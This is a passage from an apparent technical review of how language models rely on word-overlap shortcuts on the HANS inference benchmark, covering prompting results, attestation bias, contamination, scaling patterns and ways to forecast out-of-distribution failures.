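Step-by-step prompts raised balanced accuracy across the two halves of HANS for some models and lowered it for others, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that the prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. Llama 3 8B gained 21 points on the non-entailment half but lost 25 on the entailment half, so its balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. Gemini-Pro's fell from 74% to 70%. Llama 3 70B improved from 71% to 75% and Mistral-7B from 68% to 75%, while GPT-4 stayed level.

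Reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on false constituent hypotheses from 80% to 94% but lowered it on false subsequence hypotheses from 73.5% to 61.3%, and these changes nearly cancel out in its average.

The written analyses show how a model can reason its way to the answer the shortcut gives. Given the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", the model wrote that some doctors believed *that* the managers introduced the bankers, and concluded that the managers may well have done so. In another case, Gemini-Pro called "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers" syntactically identical.

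Other distractions can still mislead a model that avoids the overlap shortcut. On Yuan and colleagues' version of the negation stress test, GPT-4's accuracy with direct answers fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. A variant of the length mismatch test lowered it to 67.4%, and rewriting premises in biblical English lowered it to 70.0%. The biblical English result is the hardest to interpret because an automatic rewrite can change a premise's meaning.

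### Answering from memory

A prompted model may also label a hypothesis as entailed, whatever the premise, because it memorized the hypothesis as true during training. HANS doesn't test for this error. For example, the model might label "Paris is the capital of France" as entailed by a sentence about wheat prices.

McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, use the term attestation bias for a model's tendency to answer "entailment" more often when it treats the hypothesis as known. They first asked each model about the hypothesis alone to find out whether the model treated it as known, then compared how often it answered "entailment" for known and unknown hypotheses. Known hypotheses might really follow from their premises more often, which would explain a difference without any bias, so the researchers also replaced the premises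 with random ones. The hypotheses stayed the same but were no longer entailed, so every "entailment" answer was an error. The models made this error more often when they treated the hypothesis as known.

The result looks like that of a hypothesis-only classifier, which guesses the label without seeing the premise. But such a classifier relies on cues from the way people wrote a dataset, whereas attestation bias comes from pretraining, as *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The paper's remedy uses this bias by having the model generate factual alternatives to the original question and treating its answers to them as extra evidence about the original.

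Relying on word overlap and relying on memory cause errors on different items. A random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis, so the overlap shortcut wouldn't favour "entailment". HANS sentences are about unnamed lawyers and doctors, so a model has no memorised facts about them to use. A model could therefore score 100% on HANS and still have a strong attestation bias.

Models from 2025 and 2026 can judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable, at least when the task is clearly formal. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, and six judged validity with more than 95% accuracy. The best models' answers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, matched the conclusion's believability about as often as chance, which is the expected result if believability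 had no effect.

Memory still has a large effect on performance with ordinary text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine, and the models they tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. Answering from memory is useful in a medical assistant, but it makes these questions a weak test of whether a model can draw inferences from a passage.

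*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) finds that reasoning models do well when formal validity and everyday acceptability agree, but less well when the two differ. In those cases, ordinary models prompted to think step by step often did better than reasoning models built from the same base. MNLI's labels record everyday judgements, so this weakness could be another reason for Grok 4.7's low score.

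### Shortcuts in the newest models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested whether current models use cues in the hypothesis, such as negation words. They gave eight language models 316 new pairs, 168 written in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its best-known cues. Then they deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's lead over guessing remained:

*R* = 100 · (*s*_changed − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

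Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is chance accuracy, so *R* is 100 if the model loses no accuracy and 0 if its accuracy falls to chance. Every model, including Grok 4.7, had a higher *R* on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75) than on the others (37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way had a lower *R* on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

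So the newest models can still exploit MNLI's cues, but with the sentences intact they scored 93% to 98% on the pairs without those cues. They seem to fall back on cues when they can't work out the answer. Deleting nouns can show that a model has learned a shortcut, because it forces the model to use whatever is left. HANS leaves the sentences whole and makes the shortcut give the wrong answer, so it can show that a model uses the shortcut instead of the syntax.

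### Whether models have already seen HANS

HANS has been public since 2019, and many papers quote its pairs along with the answers. Madaan and colleagues checked for leaked test items by searching the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves for every run of eight tokens in each test pair. They found almost no matches for HANS. Large parts of MNLI did match, probably because its premises come from public texts, but the overlap didn't raise scores.

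The search is reassuring about exact copies in that one training mix, but it is less informative about HANS in general, because many HANS sentences are shorter than eight words. "The lawyer visited the doctors" has five, so an eight-word match would have to continue from the premise into the hypothesis, and the search would miss a copy with a different layout. A search for 13-word runs, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used for other datasets, would miss most HANS sentences.

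A search for copied text also can't detect whether a model has learned the templates. There are only 30, and training on pairs from them was enough for Tu and colleagues' models to get new pairs right. A language model that had learned from similar pairs could also get HANS pairs right, even if its training data contained no HANS sentences.

Contamination normally raises scores, so low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. GPT-4 got a quarter of the false subsequence hypotheses wrong, which suggests that it hadn't learned the answer to every template. Its perfect score on the false lexical overlap hypotheses could come from a grasp of syntax or from familiarity with the best-known examples. A near-perfect score on all of HANS would show that a model no longer applies the shortcut to these 15 kinds of false hypothesis, but the model might still accept other kinds.

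New test items avoid the problem of copying. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the premises for their new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. *DERELAB* (2026) generates inference problems about invented words, so models can't rely on remembered facts either. Neither set was designed to test cases where full word overlap suggests the wrong label, so they don't replace HANS.

When a language model writes the new pairs, a classifier can again predict many of the labels from the hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A BERT classifier given only the resulting hypotheses predicted the labels with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in contradictions.

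HANS's constituent pairs suggest a way around this. The same hypothesis can follow from a premise with "before" but not from one with "if", so a model can't determine the label from the hypothesis alone. A new test could pair every hypothesis with one premise that entails it and one that doesn't, using constructions that HANS doesn't include and invented nouns.

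## Comparison with U-shaped scaling and emergent abilities

The HANS curve resembles two patterns that researchers have found by testing language models of increasing size. In U-shaped scaling, accuracy falls before it rises. With emergent abilities, it stays at chance and then climbs, as balanced HANS accuracy does. The same series of models can show either pattern, depending on how many test items contradict the shortcut.

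### Three patterns of change with scale

*Inverse scaling* means that performance on a task gets worse as models get better at their training objective, which for most language models is predicting the next word. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, in which 11 of 99 submissions won prizes. One winner, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for example by redefining π as 462 and asking for its first digit.

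*U-shaped scaling* means that performance falls up to a certain model size and then recovers. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on four tasks, was U-shaped on six and improved on one. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of the tasks, where guessing scores 50%.

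| Task | Pattern | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redefine | Inverse | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |

A U doesn't always end in success. On only two of the six U-shaped tasks did the largest PaLM model beat the smallest.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an *emergent ability*, for prompted models, as one where performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stagnated until training compute reached about 3 × 10²² operations, then rose sharply. The threshold was about 6 × 10²² for a set of arithmetic problems and 2 × 10²³ for questions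 in Persian. Wu and Lo placed these thresholds by eye.

### The distractor-task account

McKenzie and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both explain many of these results by a *distractor task*, an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. One contest entry added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of", followed by the choices "dog" and "pigeon". The explanation has three stages:

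1. Small models can do neither task, so they answer more or less at random.
2. Medium-sized models know that a beagle is a dog but miss the negation. They choose "dog" and score below chance.
3. Large models take the negation into account and choose "pigeon".

Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and they didn't test it.

Hindsight Neglect is the closest of these tasks to HANS. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. The prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. In the final question, someone accepts a 94% chance of losing $50 for a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. Judging by the outcome gives the right answer on all ten examples but the wrong answer on the final question. MNLI has a similar effect, because nearly all of its full-overlap pairs support the word-overlap shortcut.

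On HANS, the distractor task is to check whether the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and the real task is to decide what follows from the premise. McKenzie and colleagues allow that a distractor task can also be a necessary step in the real task. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that BERT needs its word-matching attention heads to reject subject-object swaps. HANS also provides better evidence for the second stage than most of the contest tasks, because accuracy on its two halves shows directly whether a model follows the shortcut.

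### A U inside a balanced score

Across the three stages, accuracy should follow a different curve on each half of HANS. On the non-entailment half, a model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random is right about 67% of the time (see the section on scoring), one that always follows the shortcut scores 0%, and a fully competent one scores 100%. Accuracy on that half should therefore fall and then rise, while balanced accuracy stays at 50% before rising.

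The proportion of counterexamples determines which pattern the overall score shows. If a share *c* of the items contradicts the shortcut, the random guesser scores (1 + *c*)/3 and the shortcut model scores 1 − *c*. The change between the first two stages is

(1 − *c*) − (1 + *c*)/3 = (2 − 4*c*)/3

which is zero only when *c* is one half.

| Share of items that contradict the shortcut | Guessing | Shortcut | Competent | Pattern |
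| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 42 | 75 | 100 | Steady rise |
| 50% (HANS) | 50 | 50 | 100 | Flat, then rising |
| 75% | 58 | 25 | 100 | U-shaped |
| 100% (non-entailment half) | 67 | 0 | 100 | U-shaped |

These scores come from three idealised models, and real models may not start by guessing evenly. A new classifier with random weights may give almost every pair the same label. Its accuracy on the non-entailment half would be close to 0% if that label is entailment and close to 100% if it is neutral or contradiction. If each label is equally likely to dominate, the average over many random starts is still 67%, although no single run scores near that.

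### Looking for the falling side

Fully trained models don't show the left side of the U, even when they are tiny. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, BERT-tiny scored 64% on MNLI after one epoch and was already at 0.2% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 0.0% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and 1.3% on constituent pairs for a very small BERT with 68% on MNLI. Any fall from 67% must happen at lower MNLI accuracy, either early in fine-tuning or with very little training data.

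Accuracy does fall in both situations. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added an artificial shortcut to MNLI by putting a number in 30% of the hypotheses. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those cases, depending on the experiment. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT-base's accuracy reached about 100% on test pairs whose number matched the label and dropped to almost 0% on pairs whose number didn't.

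*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports the same pattern with the real lexical overlap shortcut. Before fine-tuning, the prompted models did better on HANS than on MNLI. With more training examples, MNLI accuracy rose and accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs reached 100%, but median accuracy on the non-entailed ones fell below 10%.

Earlier results together form a rough U for BERT-base. In the fill-in-the-blank experiment by Rajaee and colleagues, accuracy on the non-entailment half fell from 53% to almost zero. In Bandel and colleagues' longer fine-tuning, it rose from 4% to 44% on the lexical overlap part. This rise is less convincing because accuracy on the matching entailment pairs fell at the same time. RoBERTa-large shows a clearer recovery, with high accuracy on both kinds of pair.

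Pretrained models may also start with some real ability, which the derivation leaves out. Bhargava and colleagues sorted MNLI pairs by how RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label changed during training, then trained new models on the pairs where it varied most. HANS accuracy rose when RoBERTa had trained on 5% of the data, then fell before MNLI accuracy reached 60%. They report balanced accuracy, so a change in label preference alone can't explain the rise. RoBERTa apparently distinguished entailed from non-entailed examples for a while before it came to rely on the shortcut.

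Pretraining can produce a similar dip. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) tested small models throughout pretraining on whether they gave acceptable sentences a higher probability than unacceptable ones. In one construction, the models first learned to prefer the word for "any" regardless of the rest of the sentence, and accuracy fell, then recovered after about 100 million tokens.

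The direct test for HANS would be to score both halves every few dozen steps during the first epoch, starting from several random classifiers. The scoring rule could determine whether a checkpoint falls at the bottom of the U or at the top of its left side. After 5,000 training examples, most predictions in the experiment by Utama and colleagues had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of an even guess. A model that gives entailment the highest probability, 0.4, on every HANS pair scores 0% on the non-entailment half if researchers take the top label, but 100% under the summing rule.

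### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities result from how researchers score them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's probability of answering correctly may rise smoothly with scale while a score that counts only right and wrong answers jumps, as in the earlier example with steadily falling log-odds. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real.

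Others replied that some jumps survive a change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored saved versions of models on two multiple-choice exams in three ways. One was accuracy, one was the probability of the correct answer, and the third was the Brier score:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to answer *j* on question *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. All three measures began to improve when pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

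*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results count as emergent. Their score divides the range of results by the median step from one model to the next. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

The same calculation is possible for the six BERT models, from tiny to large, that Bhargava and colleagues tested. Six evenly spaced results would give a score of 5.

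| Trainer | MNLI | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.2 | 22.7 |
| Bhargava and colleagues' own | 7.6 | 12.1 |

HANS accuracy is clearly more uneven than MNLI accuracy, but the size of the difference is unreliable. The typical HANS step is only one or two points, so small changes on the flat segment change the unevenness score a lot.

A high score doesn't show what causes the jump. Counting only top labels might contribute, although the probit values suggested that it isn't the whole explanation. Researchers would need each model's AUC, the continuous score described in the section on scoring, to find out. If AUC climbs steadily from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the models are improving in a way that accuracy doesn't show, and Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies. If AUC stays near 50% until BERT-base, the jump comes from the models and not from the scoring.

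The Brier score would be a poor choice here, even though it is continuous. Suppose one model gives every HANS pair an entailment probability of 0.97 and another gives every pair 0.80. Neither model separates entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, and both have an AUC of 50%. But their Brier scores, summed over the two labels, are 0.94 and 0.68, so the second model seems much better only because it is less confident. A smooth curve on such a measure would not rule out a real jump in ability.

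Delbari and Pilehvar's probes offer some support for hidden progress. But a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's own probabilities, so AUC would be a more direct test.

### Easy and hard questions with opposite trends

Wu and Lo suggest that a flat start can also result from large changes that cancel out. They scored each model by the average of −(*p* − 1)² over all questions, where *p* is the probability of the correct answer among the available choices. They ranked the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them. In six datasets, performance on the hardest questions followed a U, while performance on the easiest ones rose, fell and then rose again. These trends roughly offset each other until performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, at about the point where overall accuracy took off.

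One of the hardest MMLU questions asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". This looks like the distractor task in the beagle example.

The sorting may create part of the pattern, because Wu and Lo ranked the questions by results from the same models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose a small model gives both answers to every two-choice question a probability of 0.5, for a score of −0.25. A somewhat larger model gives more extreme probabilities but is no more accurate. It gives the correct answer 0.7 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, so it scores −0.09 on the first group and −0.49 on the second. If the first group is then labelled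 easy and the second hard, the two show opposite trends, although the average falls only from −0.25 to −0.29. This wouldn't explain why performance on the easy questions later falls, however, and Wu and Lo warn that the pattern may not hold for every emergent ability.

HANS doesn't have this problem, because McCoy and colleagues fixed the two halves before testing any model. The gains and losses also cancel more exactly, since a model that goes from guessing to following the shortcut gains 67 points on the entailment half and loses 67 on the non-entailment half. The later rise works differently from the one on MMLU, though. By then, accuracy on the entailment half is close to 100%, so nearly all of the gain must come from the non-entailment half.

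Wu and Lo also use the two trends to predict the rise. They fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, extend both curves, and average them.

### A changing share of successful runs

Averages can also hide differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size could easily see a sudden jump.

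If a share *s* of the runs succeeds, the average is

mean = *s* · (mean of successful runs) + (1 − *s*) · (mean of failed runs)

The average can therefore change a lot while neither group of runs gets better or worse. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some U-shaped averages may arise this way, without any distractor task.

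Zhao and colleagues gave a small Qwen model new random weights in its final attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the runs split into two groups whether the researchers measured accuracy or loss, which is continuous. Many runs failed because they didn't produce answers in the required format.

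Their grammar experiment is the most similar to HANS. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a crude one based on word order. On the test sentences, the correct rule scores 100% and the word-order rule scores 0%. Networks with three layers scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

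BERT-base looks more like the three-layer networks. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs averaged 28% over the 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If each run had scored either 0% or 100%, the standard deviation would have been about 45 points (√(0.28 × 0.72) ≈ 0.45). The two clusters that Juneja and colleagues found among these runs are also too close together to explain the climb. The larger cluster averages 30.1%, so moving every run into it would raise average accuracy on these pairs by about 2.5 points and balanced HANS accuracy by about 0.4 points.

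Stronger models also don't seem to split into complete successes and complete failures. RoBERTa-base, trained with Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, averaged 77.7% on HANS over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If some runs had scored 50% and the rest 100%, the same average would have come with a standard deviation of about 25 points. These runs all started from the same pretrained weights, which may make them more alike than the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch. But the 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT-base that Sellam and colleagues tested also differed by only about 20 points on the non-entailment half. The rise on HANS therefore seems to happen mainly because typical runs improve.

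### MNLI accuracy in place of compute

Studies of emergence usually plot performance against model size or training compute, but the HANS curve plots it against MNLI accuracy. This makes the bend look sharper, because MNLI accuracy improves more slowly as models get larger. With Bhargava and colleagues' own trainer, HANS accuracy rises 0.16 points per MNLI point from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium and 4.0 from BERT-medium to BERT-large, a 25-fold increase. When the rise is measured per doubling of parameters, the bend is smaller but still there, with 0.6 points over the first range and 8.5 over the second, a 14-fold increase.

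The fine-tuned models on the HANS curve also cover a much narrower range of scale than the models in McKenzie and colleagues' contest. RoBERTa-large has about 80 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny, while the contest models covered five orders of magnitude in training compute. A U-shaped curve or a threshold that takes a thousandfold increase in scale to develop could not appear in full on the HANS curve.

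The wrong answers also come from different sources. Fine-tuning on MNLI teaches BERT the shortcut, while in the contest the misleading pattern comes from pretraining or the prompt. A prompt is easier to change than a fine-tuned model. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the Redefine prompt, the largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 69.1%, and accuracy no longer fell as model size increased. Correcting a fine-tuned BERT's errors on subject-object swaps took about 400 new training pairs.

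Tests of prompted models on HANS are closer to the usual studies of emergence. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that model size and the amount of pretraining clearly affected HANS accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the prompt, and most versions of the models did best with two solved examples.

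## Forecasting shortcut failures when MNLI accuracy gives no signal

Suppose a researcher had tested only the four smallest BERT models and wanted to predict how a much better MNLI model would do on HANS. With their own trainer, Bhargava and colleagues got MNLI scores of 67.4%, 76.3%, 78.4% and 80.0% for these models, and HANS scores of 50.0%, 52.3%, 51.1% and 52.0%. The least-squares line through the four points is

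HANS = 51.35 + 0.146 · (MNLI − 75.5)

The fitted line predicts 53.5% accuracy on HANS for a model that scores 90% on MNLI. RoBERTa-large scored 90.0% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, so the forecast is almost 29 points too low. The result also falls outside the fit's standard 95% prediction interval of 47% to 60%. Refitting on probit axes raises the forecast only to 54%.

Someone with only the stronger models would have the opposite problem. A line through BERT-base, BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models reaches 50% on HANS at about 74% on MNLI. That is too low an estimate of where the rise starts, because BERT-medium was still on the flat segment at 80%. With the standard trainer, the estimate from the same four models is 81.5%.

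A forecaster might want to predict how well an existing model would do on HANS without labelling thousands of pairs, or how well a model nobody has trained yet would do. Most of the signals researchers have tried can help only with existing models.

### Counterexamples held out from MNLI

MNLI already has some labelled pairs on which the shortcut fails, so scoring them separately requires no new labels. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on high-overlap counterexamples in the development set levels off at about the same point in fine-tuning as HANS accuracy does.

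The main difficulty is that the development set has so few non-entailment pairs with full word overlap, probably between 7 and 20. If a model gets half of 18 pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 18) ≈ 12 percentage points. A sample that size is enough to distinguish complete failure from frequent success, but an improvement from 5% to 20% could easily go undetected. Including every pair with more than 80% overlap gives a larger sample but a misleading result, because BERT-base gets 82.5% of the non-entailment pairs in that group right.

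Holding out counterexamples from the training set would help, but the models need to learn from them. One compromise is to divide the 727 that Tu and colleagues counted into five groups and fine-tune five times, leaving out a different group each time. Every model would still see 80% of the counterexamples, and the combined score would have a standard error of about two points. Pairs with an extra negation in the premise would be best scored separately, since a model can get those right without using any syntax.

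MNLI-hard, a ready-made "hard" subset of MNLI, is no substitute for HANS because it targets a different shortcut. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) describes it as the part of the MNLI test sets that excludes pairs a simple model can label correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's false subsequence hypotheses from 10% to 36% and on its false constituent hypotheses from 18% to 54%, but lowered accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs from 99.5% to 72%. Accuracy on the mismatched part of MNLI-hard fell only from 76.7% to 75.6%.

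### Ten labelled examples from the new test

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) tested how much an evaluator can learn from ten labelled out-of-domain examples. They drew hundreds of random samples of ten HANS pairs and checked how often a sample correctly showed which of two models was better on the full test.

They compared plain accuracy on the ten examples with feature attributions, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a model's answer. For subsequence pairs, their best measure used the attributions of words the two sentences share. For constituent pairs, it used the attribution of the word that decides the label, such as "unless". SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are three ways to calculate attributions. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method ranked two models correctly.

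| Ranking method | Subsequence pairs | Constituent pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Confidence in the predicted label | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Attributions, SHAP | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Attributions, LIME | 88.5 | 79.4 |
| Attributions, integrated gradients | 85.8 | 79.2 |

Attributions beat plain accuracy only with SHAP, which the researchers chose for their main results because it did best in this setting. The measures also require the evaluator to know the shortcut in advance. General measures that don't target the shortcut mostly did much worse.

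These comparisons were fairly easy because the researchers had fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different amounts of HANS, so the models' scores on subsequence pairs ranged from about 70% to almost 100%. Ordinary MNLI models score much closer together. On the same pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 66.8%, ELECTRA-base 63.5% and DeBERTa-v3-base 62.7%. When the researchers compared models with different architectures on HANS and PAWS, they could pick the better one from accuracy on ten examples only 61% of the time, and from attributions 69% to 83% of the time. But each test set had only three pairs of models, so a measure could easily do well by chance.

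It would take about 1,000 labelled pairs to distinguish 62.7% from 66.8% with reasonable confidence, assuming the two models' errors are independent. Detecting the shortcut takes far fewer if every pair comes from the non-entailment half. A model with 5% accuracy there gets at most one of ten pairs right 91% of the time, while a model with 50% accuracy does so only 1% of the time. The ten pairs should use different constructions, because a model's answers to pairs from one template tend to change together.

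Labelling ten pairs takes minutes, and computing the attributions for all of Singhal and colleagues' experiments took less than six hours of GPU time on a desktop computer.

### Confidence as a warning

A model that follows a shortcut may be more confident than one that is guessing, because its rule nearly always worked in training. This may be why confidence did so badly in the table. Yuan and colleagues, who built the Shortcut Suite, found a similar problem in large language models. The models' confidence rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut sets than on ordinary MNLI pairs.

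A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and still rely on shortcuts. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports that BERT and RoBERTa relied more on shortcuts than other models in text classification but appeared better calibrated. If a shortcut is right 89% of the time in the test data, a model that follows it with 89% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that data.

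*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that Laya-421M was the most accurate model on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, scoring 96.0%. But Laya-421M and the other model with fewer than a billion parameters rejected only 16% to 21% of HANS's false constituent hypotheses. Their calibration error on HANS was about 0.18, compared with at most 0.087 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Calculating this error requires HANS labels, so it can't be used to predict the failure in advance.

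### The shape of the loss surface

Some researchers expect a model to generalise better if it lies in a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this on 50 of the 100 BERT models from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Their main measure of sharpness is

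sharpness = max [*L*(**w** + **δ**) − *L*(**w**)], where |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight

Here *L* is the loss on a batch of training pairs, **w** the model's weights and **δ** a change to them. In the main BERT experiment, ρ was 0.0005, so each weight could change by at most 0.05% of its value. The researchers searched for the most damaging change and averaged the result over batches.

Flatter models did not reliably make fewer errors on HANS. The rank correlation between sharpness and HANS error was never above 0.04, even on the lexical overlap pairs, where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. A correlation of 0.04 means that the sharper of two models had the higher error in 52% of comparisons. Some correlations were slightly negative, but with 50 models, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero.

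Measuring sharpness requires no OOD data, which is convenient but probably also a weakness, because the calculation uses only MNLI training pairs and few of them contradict the shortcut. Andriushchenko and colleagues also show with a simple linear network that the best measure of sharpness depends on the data. They compare only models with the same architecture, since different architectures have different loss surfaces. Their method therefore couldn't have predicted RoBERTa-large's score from BERT-medium.

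The clusters that Juneja and colleagues found among the same 100 models are more informative. The smaller cluster contains only models with low HANS scores, so belonging to it is a useful warning, but scores in the larger one vary widely. To place a new model, an evaluator needs reference models from both clusters with known HANS scores. The method may not work beyond BERT, since RoBERTa showed no clear clusters.

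### Agreement between models on unlabelled pairs

It is easy to measure how often two models give the same answer without using labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when OOD accuracy is linearly related to ID accuracy, OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line when plotted against ID agreement. An evaluator can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by no more than about two percentage points on average.

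The method can also show when its estimates are unreliable. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, a straight line fitted accuracy poorly (*R*² = 0.26) and agreement just as poorly (0.23). An evaluator with only unlabelled slides would know from the poor fit for agreement not to trust the accuracy estimate.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* applied the method to language models fine-tuned on MNLI. The method's relative error was 2% to 3% on SNLI and about 0.5% on MNLI's mismatched genres. It needs at least three models, and those fine-tuned from one pretrained network must start with different randomly initialized classifiers. If they differ only in the order or choice of training data, they agree too often on OOD data. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning. But SNLI and the mismatched genres follow the straight-line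 trend, so these results don't show how well the method would work on HANS.

Published figures for BERT-base suggest that forecasting HANS accuracy from agreement between models could fail badly. Sellam and colleagues' agreement rates on MNLI and HANS give two points, one for models from the same pretraining run and one for models from different runs. On probit axes, the line through these points predicts about 81% accuracy on HANS for a model with 84% on MNLI, but the 100 runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* averaged 57%. This is only an illustration, because two points can't show whether a line fits well. But the reason for the error is clear, since models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes and so agree even when they are wrong.

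Unusually high agreement between models could itself be a warning. BERT-tiny and BERT-medium can agree on at most about 87% of MNLI pairs, because their accuracies there differ by almost 13 points. If both answer "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair, they agree more often on HANS than on MNLI. Counting the labels would be even simpler. The BERT-base models that Min and colleagues tested in 2025 labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew the true share was about half.

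Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, did include HANS in a comparison of such methods, along with SNLI, SICK, the stress tests and other NLI sets. Their own method has three steps:

1. Label the new test pairs with the fine-tuned model.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on those labels.
3. Measure the distance between its weights and those of a reference network fine-tuned on the original training data. A larger distance predicts more errors.

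The table shows how well each method's predictions matched a model's errors across test sets. The figures are *R*² values averaged over several networks. The CIFAR columns are for distorted versions of small images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | NLI sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between two models | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Projection Norm | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

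Every method did much worse on NLI. The NLI figures combine about a dozen test sets, so they don't show how well any method predicted accuracy on HANS alone, and the differences between methods may not mean much.

Another approach estimates OOD accuracy by giving some ID examples more weight. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users write simple rules that sort examples into groups, such as sentences with a negation. The program then reweights the labelled ID examples so that each group's share matches its share of the unlabelled target data.

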